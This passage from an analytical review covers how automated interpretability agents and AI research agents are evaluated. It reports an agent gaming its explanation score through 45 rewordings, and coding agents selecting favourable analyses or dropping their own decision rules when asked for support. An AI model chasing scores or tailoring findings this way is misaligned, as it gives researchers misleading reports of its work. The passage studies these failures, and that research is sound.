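| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | A long list of tokens that missed activity at paragraph breaks |
| Describes the input when the feature is about the output | 7 | Input patterns for a feature that anticipates words related to applications |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | 89 words on weekdays and times for a feature about dates in event announcements |
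| Factually wrong | 2 | "Short substrings" for tokens that end in "u" |

Of the 50 descriptions, 16 were misleading about the feature. This count excludes the long or unclear ones, which could still be correct. With a sample of this size, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 52%. The explainer was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might make fewer factual errors.

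A stronger explainer wouldn't help with the output features, because the passages don't contain the relevant evidence. EleutherAI describes a feature that was active on a jumble of function words and punctuation. The explainer found no pattern until it also received a list of the words that the feature makes the network more likely to produce next, which included "her", "she" and "herself". Software can compute this list directly from the network's weights, but according to Parkhamchuk and Payne, Delphi doesn't use it.

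A feature with a clear input pattern can still have a different effect on the output. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of a feature that is active on words about cats and promotes words such as "cute" and "lovely". Among features with reliable descriptions of both input and output, the two descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7%, so a single label for such a feature would cover at most one of them.

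### Why the experts scored lowest

Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent to avoid these failures. It could fetch examples from the whole range of strengths, write its own test sentences, and steer the network by strengthening or weakening a feature while the network writes. They also asked human interpretability experts to describe the features with similar tools. The table shows the average scores on the 27 features that all three described. The embedding score uses a small model to convert the description and the passages into lists of numbers, then measures whether the passages with activity are closer to the description than the passages without it.

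| Described by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Best on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 features |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 features |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 feature |

The post's opening summary compares 58% for the experts with 82% and 84% for the others, but the 58% is a detection score and the other two figures are averages. The experts' average is still 14 to 16 points lower.

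Either the experts described the features less accurately, or the scoring method penalizes careful descriptions. The best evidence for the second explanation is a feature that Delphi described as "the phrase 'so far'". That description scored 97.5% on detection, while the experts' description, which added "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. Even if the two added phrases were wrong, they are rare in random passages and could have lowered the score by only a few points. Most of the 38-point difference must therefore come from how the scorer, again Claude Haiku 4.5, applied the longer description.

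Another of the experts' descriptions, about grammatical words in nonstandard uses, scored 30.5% on detection. An uninformative description would score about 50%, so the scorer was systematically choosing the wrong passages. Parkhamchuk and Payne report that the description held up when they tested it by hand. For the feature that anticipates words related to applications, the experts' description named the effect on the output and scored 55%, while Delphi's described input patterns and scored 85.5%. To use the experts' description, the scorer had to work out which passages would activate the feature from a statement about the next word, and detection wasn't designed for that.

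Earlier comparisons also suggest that people are not simply worse at describing features. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4's explanations were worse than people's. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions by Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about the same as human ones. The experts in the 2026 study wrote descriptions with edge cases and limits to satisfy the five requirements, not to help a small model sort passages.

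None of this proves that the experts' descriptions were better. Parkhamchuk and Payne chose the requirements and also judged the descriptions by them. The near tie on the embedding score suggests that the experts identified the right subject, but this score agrees only weakly with human ratings. A fairer test would use passages that differ only in the qualification, such as "don't stop" and "bus stop", and a scorer able to apply that qualification.

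Parkhamchuk and Payne see the low human scores as weak evidence that the features are messy, which limits how well any description can score. But if the scorer misapplied the experts' descriptions, we can't infer that limit from their scores. Delphi's scores were also below the limit, since a simple script that tried several ways of describing each feature and kept the highest-scoring result beat both Delphi and the agent.

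### Forty-five rewordings

The agent could see its explanation score while it worked, and it began trying to raise it. On one feature, it ran five rounds of tests on four theories. It then rewrote its description 45 times in a row to gain two percentage points, without investigating the feature further. A gain that small may be due to chance, because on a test with 200 passages, the choice of passages alone typically shifts a score of 85% by two or three points.

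Score chasing also affected which tools the agent used. It could use steering to identify output features, the kind that Delphi most consistently gets wrong, but it rarely did because steering results don't raise detection or fuzzing scores. As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised the agent's instructions, its descriptions came to resemble Delphi's. They cite the correlation of 0.81 between the agent's scores and Delphi's as a sign of this, although some features are easier than others for any method, which would also produce a correlation.

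The agent's other weakness was memory, the same difficulty with long records that the previous section described. Its investigations ran from 60,000 to 350,000 tokens. In several of them, it reached a correct description partway through, kept refining it, and ended with a worse one. Its final answers relied on the most recent results and left out important early observations. It consistently helped to give the agent a tool for saving observations and to make it reread them before writing the description.

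When the agent succeeded, its descriptions were shorter and easier to read than Delphi's. For example, it correctly identified a feature as responding to nouns related to television, while Delphi's description named the preposition "on". But the agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, or roughly $6,000 to $28,000 for all the features of this one autoencoder.

### Good scores for networks that learned nothing

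A high explanation score does not necessarily show that the network has learned the concept in the description. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of similar size, which removed everything the networks had learned. In other versions, they kept only the trained representations of individual tokens or used the weights from before training began. They trained new autoencoders on each version and had Llama 3.1 70B describe and score 100 features per autoencoder.

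In many cases, the random networks' features scored about as well as the trained ones'. The gap was clearer in the smallest models and narrowed in the larger ones. As a further control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained network new random numbers each time a token occurred, so the same word had a different input every time. The features from this control scored close to chance, which shows that the scoring method doesn't give every feature a high score.

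A random network passes the test because it still turns the same word into similar internal states each time. An autoencoder can detect this similarity and produce a feature for a single word, such as "papers". A description that names the word is then correct, and its score is justified. The control therefore shows that a good average score is no evidence that the features reflect anything learned in training, but it doesn't show that the descriptions are false or that the features of trained networks are meaningless.

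Paulo and colleagues had run a different control, keeping the trained network but randomizing the autoencoder. The median fuzzing score fell from 76% to 55%. Good scores thus depend on a trained autoencoder, but not necessarily on a trained network.

Some descriptions also made the random features sound much more sophisticated than they were. One feature was active on the string of letters "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but the explainer described it as responding to nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something.

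Heap and colleagues could tell trained networks from random ones by measuring how widely each feature's activity spread over different tokens. In random networks, most features were active on only one or a few tokens in every layer, whereas in trained networks the spread grew toward the later layers. Only trained networks had features that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. Parkhamchuk and Payne's results fit this. The best description of each feature scored 92% on average where a single token accounted for at least half of the activity, and 77% where no token accounted for a tenth, though each group had only five features. An autoencoder can therefore get a high average score just by having many single-token features.

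EleutherAI describes a low-compute test for features that respond to a particular word regardless of context. Software places the word among 19 random tokens and checks whether the feature is still active. If it usually is, a researcher can set the feature aside before averaging the scores. The researcher can then run the whole procedure on a randomized copy of the network, as a form of null data, to see how much of the remaining score depends on training.

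### Running the network on new sentences

Detection and fuzzing rely on a model's predictions of what a feature would do. An agent with access to the network can also write new sentences and measure the feature's actual response. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents a system of two agents that works this way. One searches for features whose activity separates groups of prompts, such as those in Spanish from those in other languages. The other starts from a one-shot description and revises it up to four times. For each version, it writes 12 prompts that should make the feature active and 12 that shouldn't, and runs them through the network. The system ranks all the versions by their average rank on seven measures. Four of these resemble Delphi's scores, and two compare the feature's actual activity on the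 two sets of prompts.

One feature shows why descriptions should be tested against a feature's real activity. The one-shot description was about knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting, and it left out that the passages were in informal French. It still scored 0.89 out of 1 on the system's version of detection, but prompts written to match it made the feature no more active than control prompts did. The top-ranked revision mentioned French, and prompts written to match it made the feature much more active than the controls did.

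The measurement is noisy, though, because a test with a dozen prompts on each side depends heavily on which prompts the model writes. Two other revisions of this description have almost the same meaning, but the prompts for one produced a strong effect in the expected direction, and the prompts for the other produced a moderate effect in the opposite direction.

Overall, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised description ranked first for 63.5% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures are less impressive than they look because each original competed with four revisions. If all five descriptions were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time by chance. Claude's result is 50 of 60 features, compared with 48 expected by chance. With GPT-4o mini, the original ranked first more often than any single revision. The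 revisions resemble one another, so the rate expected by chance may be somewhat below 80%, and the revisions may still be better than the original. Comparing the original directly with the last revision would settle whether they are.

The system has two advantages over the agent that Parkhamchuk and Payne built. It keeps several competing descriptions and reports all of them when a feature seems to have more than one meaning. It is also cheap, at about $0.006 per feature with GPT-4o mini, although that is 34 times the cost of a one-shot description. Like their agent, it leaves steering out of the ranking by default, so describing what a feature does to the output does not improve a description's rank.

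Liu and colleagues score the two sides separately. For the input side, a model writes prompts that the description covers and near misses that it excludes. The score is the harmonic mean, 2AB / (A + B), of the share of covered prompts that activate the feature (A) and the share of near misses that don't (B). For the feature that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't", the description "the word 'stop'" is too broad. If only 3 of 10 sentences with "stop" activate the feature and none of the near misses do, the score is 0.46. A description that mentions only "don't" is too narrow. All 10 covered sentences may activate the feature, but 4 of 10 near misses may also activate it because they contain "won't stop", which gives a score of 0.75. Unlike detection with random passages, this test penalizes both errors, provided that the model includes a sentence with "won't" among the near misses.

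On 100 features, Liu and colleagues' agent scored 91.4% on this measure, compared with 78.3% for an earlier agent. The comparison favors their agent because it received the same kind of score as feedback while it worked. But merely rewording a description is less likely to raise a score that depends on the network's real activity.

Agents also misread the measurements they make. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) reversed the task by having ten agents search 131,072 features for the one that best matches a given concept. For "cat", Claude Opus 5 tested a promising feature on "copycat killer" and "catalytic converter", found that it was active on both, and correctly rejected it. For Portuguese, however, the same model wrote a sensible set of translated sentences but submitted a feature that was more active on the English sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81).

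On average, the best agent's features scored 93 out of 100 at separating texts about the concept from other texts, close to the 99 scored by features that experts chose. When Tan and colleagues used the chosen features to steer the network's writing toward the concept, the best agent's features scored 31 and the experts' scored 58. The Portuguese feature that Claude Opus 5 submitted had no effect on the writing. Researchers who want to use a feature to change a network's behavior therefore have to test it by steering, even if its description accurately predicts when it is active.

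## Agents that investigate circuits and behavior

Software can check a description of a single feature against a record of when the feature is active. There is no comparable check for a component's role in a circuit, because the role is itself an interpretation. Researchers therefore often test an agent by checking whether it reaches an explanation that human experts have already published. Haklay and colleagues ran such a test and then examined how good a measure agreement with the experts is.

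### Six published circuits

They collected six circuit analyses from earlier papers. In each one, researchers had found the circuit's components, sorted them into groups and described what each group does.

| What the network has to do | Network | Components | Published groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the person who receives something | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| The same | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
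| Complete a year so that a war ends after it began | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 |
| Give the last letter of an acronym | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Give the color of an object in a list | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Name the object in a given box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is the part of a layer that processes each token separately.

The agent worked in the rounds of hypotheses and experiments described in the first section. Besides attention patterns and activation patching, it could use the logit lens, which translates a component's output into the words it makes the network favor. Another tool numbered the tokens in a sentence so that the agent could run its experiments on the right one. Once the agent had described every component, Claude Opus 4.1 sorted the descriptions into groups. GPT-5, as the judge, then matched each description to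 a published one.

The agent did fairly well on this test but didn't consistently match the experts. After 6,382 tool calls, it was only about as good as the one-shot version, which ran no experiments.

The scoring is also coarse. In the circuit for years, one published group is the eight heads and the other is the four MLPs, so anyone who knows whether a component is a head or an MLP can pick the right group. For circuits with three groups, random matching would be right about a third of the time.

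### When the published account is doubtful

The agent sometimes disagreed with the experts because the experts' description was too simple. For example, the "previous-token" head in Pythia-160M from the first section usually puts its highest attention weight on a token other than the previous one.

The box circuit has many more such cases. The original paper describes 40 of its heads as fetching the object from the box in question. Haklay and colleagues checked these heads on 500 examples, and only 12 of the 40 gave the correct object their highest weight in more than half of them. One head gave the correct object its highest weight in 2% of the examples. For another head, the logit lens ranked a wrong object first in 66% of the examples.

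Heads that are unreliable individually can still do a job together, so the published account of the group could still be correct despite these numbers. But the numbers make that account a poor answer key for single heads. The judge may mark an agent wrong for accurately describing an unreliable head, while an agent that repeats the published label gets full credit.

### Memory and informed guessing

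Claude Opus 4.1 may also have memorized some of the answers. Haklay and colleagues asked it to list the attention heads in GPT-2's circuit for naming the recipient, without running any experiments. The answer they print places 16 of its 18 heads in their published groups. GPT-5, the judge, had also memorized part of the circuit.

The analyses gave little sign of this. Claude never stated that it recognized the circuit, and it mostly avoided the original paper's terms, though one of the one-shot answers called a head a "name mover", as the paper does. Both systems made mistakes even though the model had memorized nearly the whole answer, so an imperfect score is no evidence that a model worked from the data.

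Guessing is harder to detect. Claude said it didn't know the box circuit, but then explained how such a circuit would have to work. The network would link each object to its box, store the link, and retrieve the object when the text named the box again. Claude gave this explanation without running an experiment, and it broadly agrees with the published account. Researchers have published only a few circuits, most of them for simple tasks, so a well-informed guess will often be close.

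To find out how much Claude relied on the evidence, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the tool results for the recipient circuit by mixing each one with a randomly shuffled copy of itself in varying proportions. Both systems did almost as well as before until the shuffled copy made up more than 70% of the mix, then did much worse. Memory alone can't explain the scores, since corrupting the evidence wouldn't have affected a model that ignored it.

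The results below 70% shuffling are harder to interpret. Suppose a head gives the recipient's name a weight of 0.87. In a mix that is 70% shuffled, this peak shrinks to about 0.26, and a false peak of about 0.61 appears on some other word. A model could still find the real peak by comparing several sentences, because the real peak always falls on the recipient while the false one moves around. But it could also get the same scores by relying on memory.

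Researchers who use agents to recheck social science studies have the same problem. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) describes a test in which the agent receives a study's reference and main claim, but no data, and has to state the effect size. If the answer is very close to the published value, the study counts as possibly contaminated. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reports that giving agents the paper itself makes them more accurate but less useful as independent checks.

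For circuits, the equivalent would be to ask the model for an explanation before showing it any results, score that explanation in the usual way, and credit the agent only with any improvement over that score.

### Circuits built from known programs

Researchers can also avoid published circuits. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) uses 84 small networks that other researchers built from short programs. One program computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x". A compiler turns each program into a network, and further training makes the weights look more natural without changing what each component does. The programs therefore specify the correct role of all 163 components.

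Khan and colleagues had an agent give each component of a network one of five role labels and then identify the task the whole network performs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was best at labeling, with 79% correct, compared with 44% for always picking the most common label. Gemini 3.1 Pro was best at identifying the task, with 83%.

The stronger models' hypotheses nearly always followed from what they had observed, but the models had more trouble testing those hypotheses. In a sample of 17 components, GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but only 52% of its code ran without an error across the benchmark. Claude's code ran without an error 93% of the time, but its tests more often left part of the hypothesis untested.

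The researchers also tested the agent on ten components of Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, that were related to adding three numbers. Some of these components looked important through the logit lens, but changing them had little effect on the answer. Claude described eight of the ten correctly. Gemini described only one correctly, mainly because it mistook signals that correlated with the right answer for causes of it. Ten components are too few to rank the models, but Gemini's failure shows that a good score on small artificial networks may not carry over to real ones.

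### Right answers without a test

Even a reliable answer key doesn't show how an agent reached its answer. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of their circuits to Claude Code without prescribing a method. It identified the task 77% of the time, the same rate as their own agent, whose procedure required testing every hypothesis. When they read through Claude Code's work, they found that in only 15 of the 31 cases it had changed something inside the network and observed the effect. In 12 others it had only looked at the network's activity, and in the remaining four it had guessed the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network.

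A good investigation can also get no credit. Haklay and colleagues show part of the agent's work on head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2. The agent noticed that the head attends to the recipient's name and proposed five explanations. It then wrote sentences with verbs other than "gave", reversed the order of the names and added a third person. The one-shot version can't do any of this, but a judge who compares only final answers has no reason to rate it lower.

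In the same final answer, the agent concluded that the head works only for human names and added that this "makes evolutionary sense" because of how people interact. None of the experiments addressed that explanation. A judge checking whether the answer matches "name mover" would have no reason to object to the explanation.

A reviewer can instead examine the code and data behind a result. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an agent that reruns interpretability research and checks it against a checklist. They applied it to 30 projects, 20 by AI agents and ten by people, and more than 90% had at least one problem with reproducibility. This figure overstates how serious the problems were, because failing one item in any of three runs was enough to count, and many failures were software errors. In one of the more serious cases, an agent reported a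 correlation of 0.66, but rerunning the analysis gave 0.72 because the agent had used only some of the examples.

The reviewing agent found 67 of the 87 problems that human experts had identified, and 51 that they had missed. Its agreement with the experts was above 80%, but fell to about 45% when it couldn't run the code or could read only the report. Three of the researchers served as the experts, so their judgment of the agent wasn't fully independent.

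### Exchanging parts between heads

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require an expert's explanation. An attention head has one set of weights that determines which tokens it attends to and another that determines what information it passes on. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the network's behavior.

For every pair of heads in a circuit, the researchers swapped the two sets separately and measured how much the network's next-word probabilities changed on 40 examples. They used the average of the two changes as the distance between the heads. In a good grouping, each head should be close to the others in its group and far from the rest.

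The silhouette score measures this. For each head, *a* is its average distance to the other heads in its group, and *b* is its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The head's score is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of *a* and *b*. If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.3, the score is 0.33. The grouping's score is the average over all heads and ranges from −1 to 1.

Random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18, and the experts' groupings between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent and the one-shot version averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, depending on the circuit, so they did better than chance but mostly worse than the experts. On four of the five circuits, groupings with higher scores agreed more with the published ones.

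Haklay and colleagues call the test a proof of concept. It doesn't use the agent's descriptions of the groups, so an agent could sort the heads perfectly, describe every group wrongly and still get the top score. A grouping that the model memorized from a paper also scores as well as one it worked out. If two heads barely influence the network, swapping their weights changes little, so they look alike whatever they do. The method is most useful for choosing among several runs of the same agent when there is no reference answer to compare them with.

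### Explaining behavior by editing the prompt

A model's behavior is easier to test than the role of an attention head, because anyone can change the prompt and see what happens. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, a system developed at Anthropic that looks for odd behavior in language models and investigates the cause by changing the prompt.

CHIVE collects 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, most from real conversations. A model reads the responses and flags unexpected behavior. An agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each, it edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and measures how often the behavior still occurs. Finally, a judge rates how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. An investigation costs about one to two dollars.

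In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B was explaining code that included a function called randomNum, with parameters named "max" and "min". Gemma wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9. It actually returns numbers from 2 to 11, because the code adds the second parameter to a random number from 0 to 9. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30.

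The explanation "Gemma relies on the parameter names" helps predict what Gemma would do with different code, and that prediction could have failed. "Gemma misunderstood the range" plausibly describes the original response but doesn't help anyone make such a prediction. Karvonen and colleagues regard the agent's written explanations as often compelling but probably wrong or incomplete in many cases, and they use only the measured results of the edits as correct answers in their data.

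### Interpretability tools and the transcript

They used those results to test whether looking inside a model helps explain its behavior. They turned the experiments into claims that a certain edit would change how often a behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counted as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15. They left out the cases in between. A second model then estimated the probability that each claim was true.

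This predictor always had the conversation as input. In some runs, it could also use one of three tools that read Gemma's internal state. The first was an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about that state. The second was a natural-language autoencoder, which describes the state in free text. The third was a sparse autoencoder with ready-made feature descriptions, like those in the previous section.

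The table shows how often the predictor gave a true claim a higher probability than a false one, where guessing would give 50%.

| Available to the predictor | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 81.9% | 79.3% | 81.4% |
| With activation oracle | 81.0% | 78.4% | 81.0% |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 81.2% | 65.4% | 80.8% |
| With sparse autoencoder | 80.9% | 74.6% | 81.2% |

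No tool helped any of the three predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini clearly worse. Allowing more tool calls didn't change the result for Claude. An overnight run in which Claude Fable 5 tried to find better instructions for using the tools didn't change it either.

The tools influenced the answers and sometimes improved them, but their output mostly repeated what was already in the conversation. The natural-language autoencoder explicitly gave the edited detail as the cause of the behavior in only three of 479 true claims.

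Plausible output could also mislead the predictor. In one conversation, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that setting stopped the behavior. The autoencoder's descriptions were about examples of famous streamers. Because xqc is a famous streamer, the predictor concluded that the default setting didn't matter. It had leaned toward the right answer without the autoencoder's descriptions.

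### How far the negative result reaches

The same kinds of tools have done better in tests where researchers train a model to have a hidden behavior. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found that tools that read or modify a model's internal state helped an agent uncover some planted behaviors, though tools that only send prompts worked best. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this training leaves unusual concepts in the model's internal state, which stand out because they appear nowhere in the conversation. The causes in CHIVE, by contrast, are ordinary details of the prompt.

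CHIVE's test also favors methods that work from text alone, because every correct answer comes from editing a prompt. One of the researchers makes this point in the forum post *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, but still counts the result as evidence against the tools. The post gives the example of a model that refrains from harming someone because it suspects a test. It is very hard to write a version of such a scenario that the model would believe is real, so examining the model's internals may be the only option. The tools tested were also only one way to look inside a model. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, traced the influence of a user's suggestion inside two models, even when the responses didn't mention it, and confirmed the influence by patching.

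Karvonen and colleagues tested another defense of the tools, that they suggest explanations nobody would have thought of. They took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had supposedly done this and described each behavior to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes and may have hinted at them, but the result suggests that informed guessing is as much of a problem here as it is with circuits.

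Anthropic uses such tools in the safety reports it publishes with new models. In the company's summary of the work, Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on the tools as only "suggestive evidence" and stating which conclusions a reader could have drawn from the transcript alone.

### Clusters from 100,000 chats

CHIVE starts from one odd behavior at a time. In a short exploratory project at a larger scale, researchers used a language model to look for anything notable in 100,000 chat transcripts, mostly to learn about Google's Gemini models. They split each transcript into the user's messages, the model's reasoning and its responses. A language model saw one part at a time and listed 10 to 20 notable properties of it, such as "uses emojis" or "backtracks in reasoning". Software grouped properties with similar meanings into clusters, and a language model read 100 examples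 from each cluster and named it.

The clusters looked coherent. Some described behavior a safety researcher would want to know about, such as Gemini getting stuck in a loop or considering whether a scenario was real or a roleplay.

The researchers then tested whether the properties of a user's messages predicted which of the 1,000 most common clusters would appear in the reasoning and the response. They mostly didn't, and most of the successes were obvious, such as messages in Portuguese predicting responses in Portuguese. The researchers measured success by the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the share of predicted cases that were real and the share of real cases that the method predicted. The best response cluster scored 0.89, the best reasoning cluster scored 0.78, and the fifth-best reasoning cluster scored only 0.53.

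A fairly accurate method can still get a low F1 score when the behavior it predicts is rare. If a behavior occurs in 1% of chats, a method that catches 90% of the cases and raises a false alarm in 5% of the other chats scores only about 0.26. The prediction method was also simple, and the short property lists may have omitted whatever triggered the behavior. The clusters may therefore be meaningful despite the low scores, but the scores do show that a behavior can have a clear name and still be hard to predict. To find out why Gemini gets stuck in loops, a researcher could take chats from that cluster, change one part of the user's message at a time, and count how often Gemini still gets stuck.

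## How the wording of a request changes the finding

Karvonen and colleagues edited prompts to find out what had caused a model's behavior. A researcher's request for an analysis is also a prompt, and its wording can change the answer even if the data stay the same. Misleading labels on a plot can also change the answer, but in a suggestive prompt the hint comes from the user, who often doesn't mean to mislead.

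### Five requests about the same plots

Suppose the researcher with the 144 attention plots suspects that layer 4 of GPT-2 specializes in attending to the previous token. The table shows a neutral request and four suggestive ones.

| What the request does | Example |
|---|---|
| Stays neutral | "Describe the attention pattern in each of these 144 plots." |
| Names a hypothesis | "Are previous-token heads more common in layer 4 than in other layers?" |
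| States a belief | "I think layer 4 specializes in the previous token. What do the plots show?" |
| Asks for support | "Use these plots to show that layer 4 specializes in the previous token." |
| Demands significance | "Find a statistically significant difference between layer 4 and the other layers." |

Stating a hypothesis in the request specifies what to measure but leaves both "yes" and "no" as acceptable answers. If the user also states a belief, the request shows which answer would please them. A request for support assumes the answer, so the model can report a contrary finding only by refusing part of the task. A demand for significance specifies how strong the evidence should look before anyone has examined it.

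### Beliefs

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) tested how stating a belief and asking for support affect the finding when the question is whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as unemployment benefits. In an earlier project, 73 teams of human researchers had analyzed the same survey data, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

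Alizadeh and colleagues gave these data to Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, and to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.5. Each agent did the whole analysis 20 times with each of three versions of the request. In each run, the agent had to write a research plan before running any analysis, carry out the plan, and choose one verdict: the data support the hypothesis, they don't support it, or they can't test it.

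One version of the request began by telling the agent that it was a social scientist who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The average estimate hardly changed, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both agents. Claude Code found support for that belief in 5 of 20 runs instead of 2, and Codex in 4 instead of 3. Differences this small can easily arise by chance, but 20 runs are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

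The paper reports that the belief changed the agents' methods. For example, Claude Code included more countries, and Codex made its statistical models more elaborate. But no change in any single choice was large enough to rule out chance, and the two agents' changes were unrelated. The evidence that conclusions stayed roughly the same is stronger than the evidence that methods changed.

Two details of the prompts make this weaker evidence about an ordinary user who writes "I think". The prompt assigned the belief to the agent rather than to the user, so the agent had nobody to please by agreeing. Every version also included an earlier study's finding of no general effect and an instruction to test whether that finding was robust, so even the neutral request contained a hint, in the opposite direction.

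In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran nearly 5,000 analyses with four models on three datasets. One question was whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Describing the hypothesis as plausible instead of implausible made only a modest difference to how often the models found support for it.

### Requests for support

In the third version of the immigration task, Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best matched the hypothesis. Claude Code found support for the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2. Its estimates changed much less. The share of estimates that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose from 19% to 26%, and that rise could be due to chance.

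The verdicts could change without the estimates because a verdict also depends on which results the agent counts as support. A decision rule settles this in advance. One such rule requires significantly negative effects on at least four of the six social policies in the survey. Only about a quarter of the estimates are significantly negative, so a typical run would fail that test. Without a rule, the agent can note that most of the same estimates are negative and call that support.

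In one run, the agent adopted a rule of this kind after seeing the results. It concluded that the data supported the hypothesis because 16 of its 18 main estimates pointed in the expected direction. But the estimates all came from the same surveys, so one small quirk in the data could have pushed most of them the same way.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change in verdicts mainly to missing rules, and their counts can be used to check this explanation. The table shows ranges because the paper gives only a minimum for one of the groups.

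| Claude Code's request | Plans with a rule | Of these, found support | Plans without a rule | Of these, found support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 11 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Asks for support | 8 | 6–8 | 12 | 10–12 |

Only three more plans lacked a rule than under the neutral request, but 16 more runs found support, so missing rules can't explain most of the change. Even when the plan contained a rule, at least three quarters of the runs found support, compared with none under the neutral request. The number of conclusions that quoted a rule from the plan fell from 10 to 2, so in at least six runs Claude Code wrote a rule and then didn't mention it in its conclusion. A few lines of code can make sure that a written rule is applied.

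Codex found support in 5 runs instead of 3, and its share of significantly negative estimates rose only from 23% to 25%. It wrote slightly more rules than before, in 3 plans instead of none. More of its rules also accepted a significant result for either the number of immigrants in a country or the recent inflow, which gives the hypothesis two chances to be supported.

The share of Codex's estimates that significantly contradicted the hypothesis fell from 16% to 5%. Alizadeh and colleagues take this as a sign that the request didn't influence its choice of methods. But the drop may be due to chance, and an agent looking for results that support the hypothesis would also produce fewer that contradict it, so the drop isn't evidence against such influence.

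Claude Code may not have done anything wrong, since it had been told to select agreeable results, but it had also been told not to tune results. The two agents may have differed mostly in which instruction they followed. The user knows what they requested, but a colleague who sees only the word "support" would be misled.

The pattern also appears outside Claude Code. In the experiment by Bertran and colleagues, the strongest request explicitly encouraged p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a low p-value. The share of verdicts that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with this request than with one that called the hypothesis implausible, depending on the dataset.

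Bertran and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit every run for invented results and serious errors of method. The audit rejected 23% of runs with the neutral request, 53% when the request was for supporting analyses within conventional practice, and 57% when the request encouraged p-hacking. Requests for support led to more bad analyses as well as more findings in favor of the hypothesis. The wording still shifted the results among the runs that passed the audit.

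### When the estimates move too

Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, found that wording can change the estimates themselves. They simulated prices at 50 hospitals, 18 of which went through a merger. After the merger, prices gradually rose by 7% to 10% in three departments and didn't change in the other three. Fourteen models analyzed the data with code, using three versions of the request. The neutral version began "I want to determine whether hospitals raise prices", and in the other two, the user wanted to show that they do or that they don't. The experiment also used a copy of the data relabeled as retail sales, and it produced 2,160 responses in total.

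Asking the best models to show an increase generally raised their estimates, and asking them to show no increase moved the estimates toward zero. The shift toward zero was especially strong for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4.

This seems to contradict the immigration experiment, but part of the difference comes from the scoring. Allen and Peterson recorded a conclusion of "no effect" as an estimate of zero. If a model calculated an increase of 1.8% and then dismissed it as no effect, the result lowered the average as if the model had calculated zero. Some of the apparent change in estimates may therefore be a change in how the models interpreted their results.

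The hospital data also gave the models a wider choice of correctly calculated averages to report. The average is about 2% over the whole period after the merger, about 4% across all departments at the end, and about 8% for the three affected departments.

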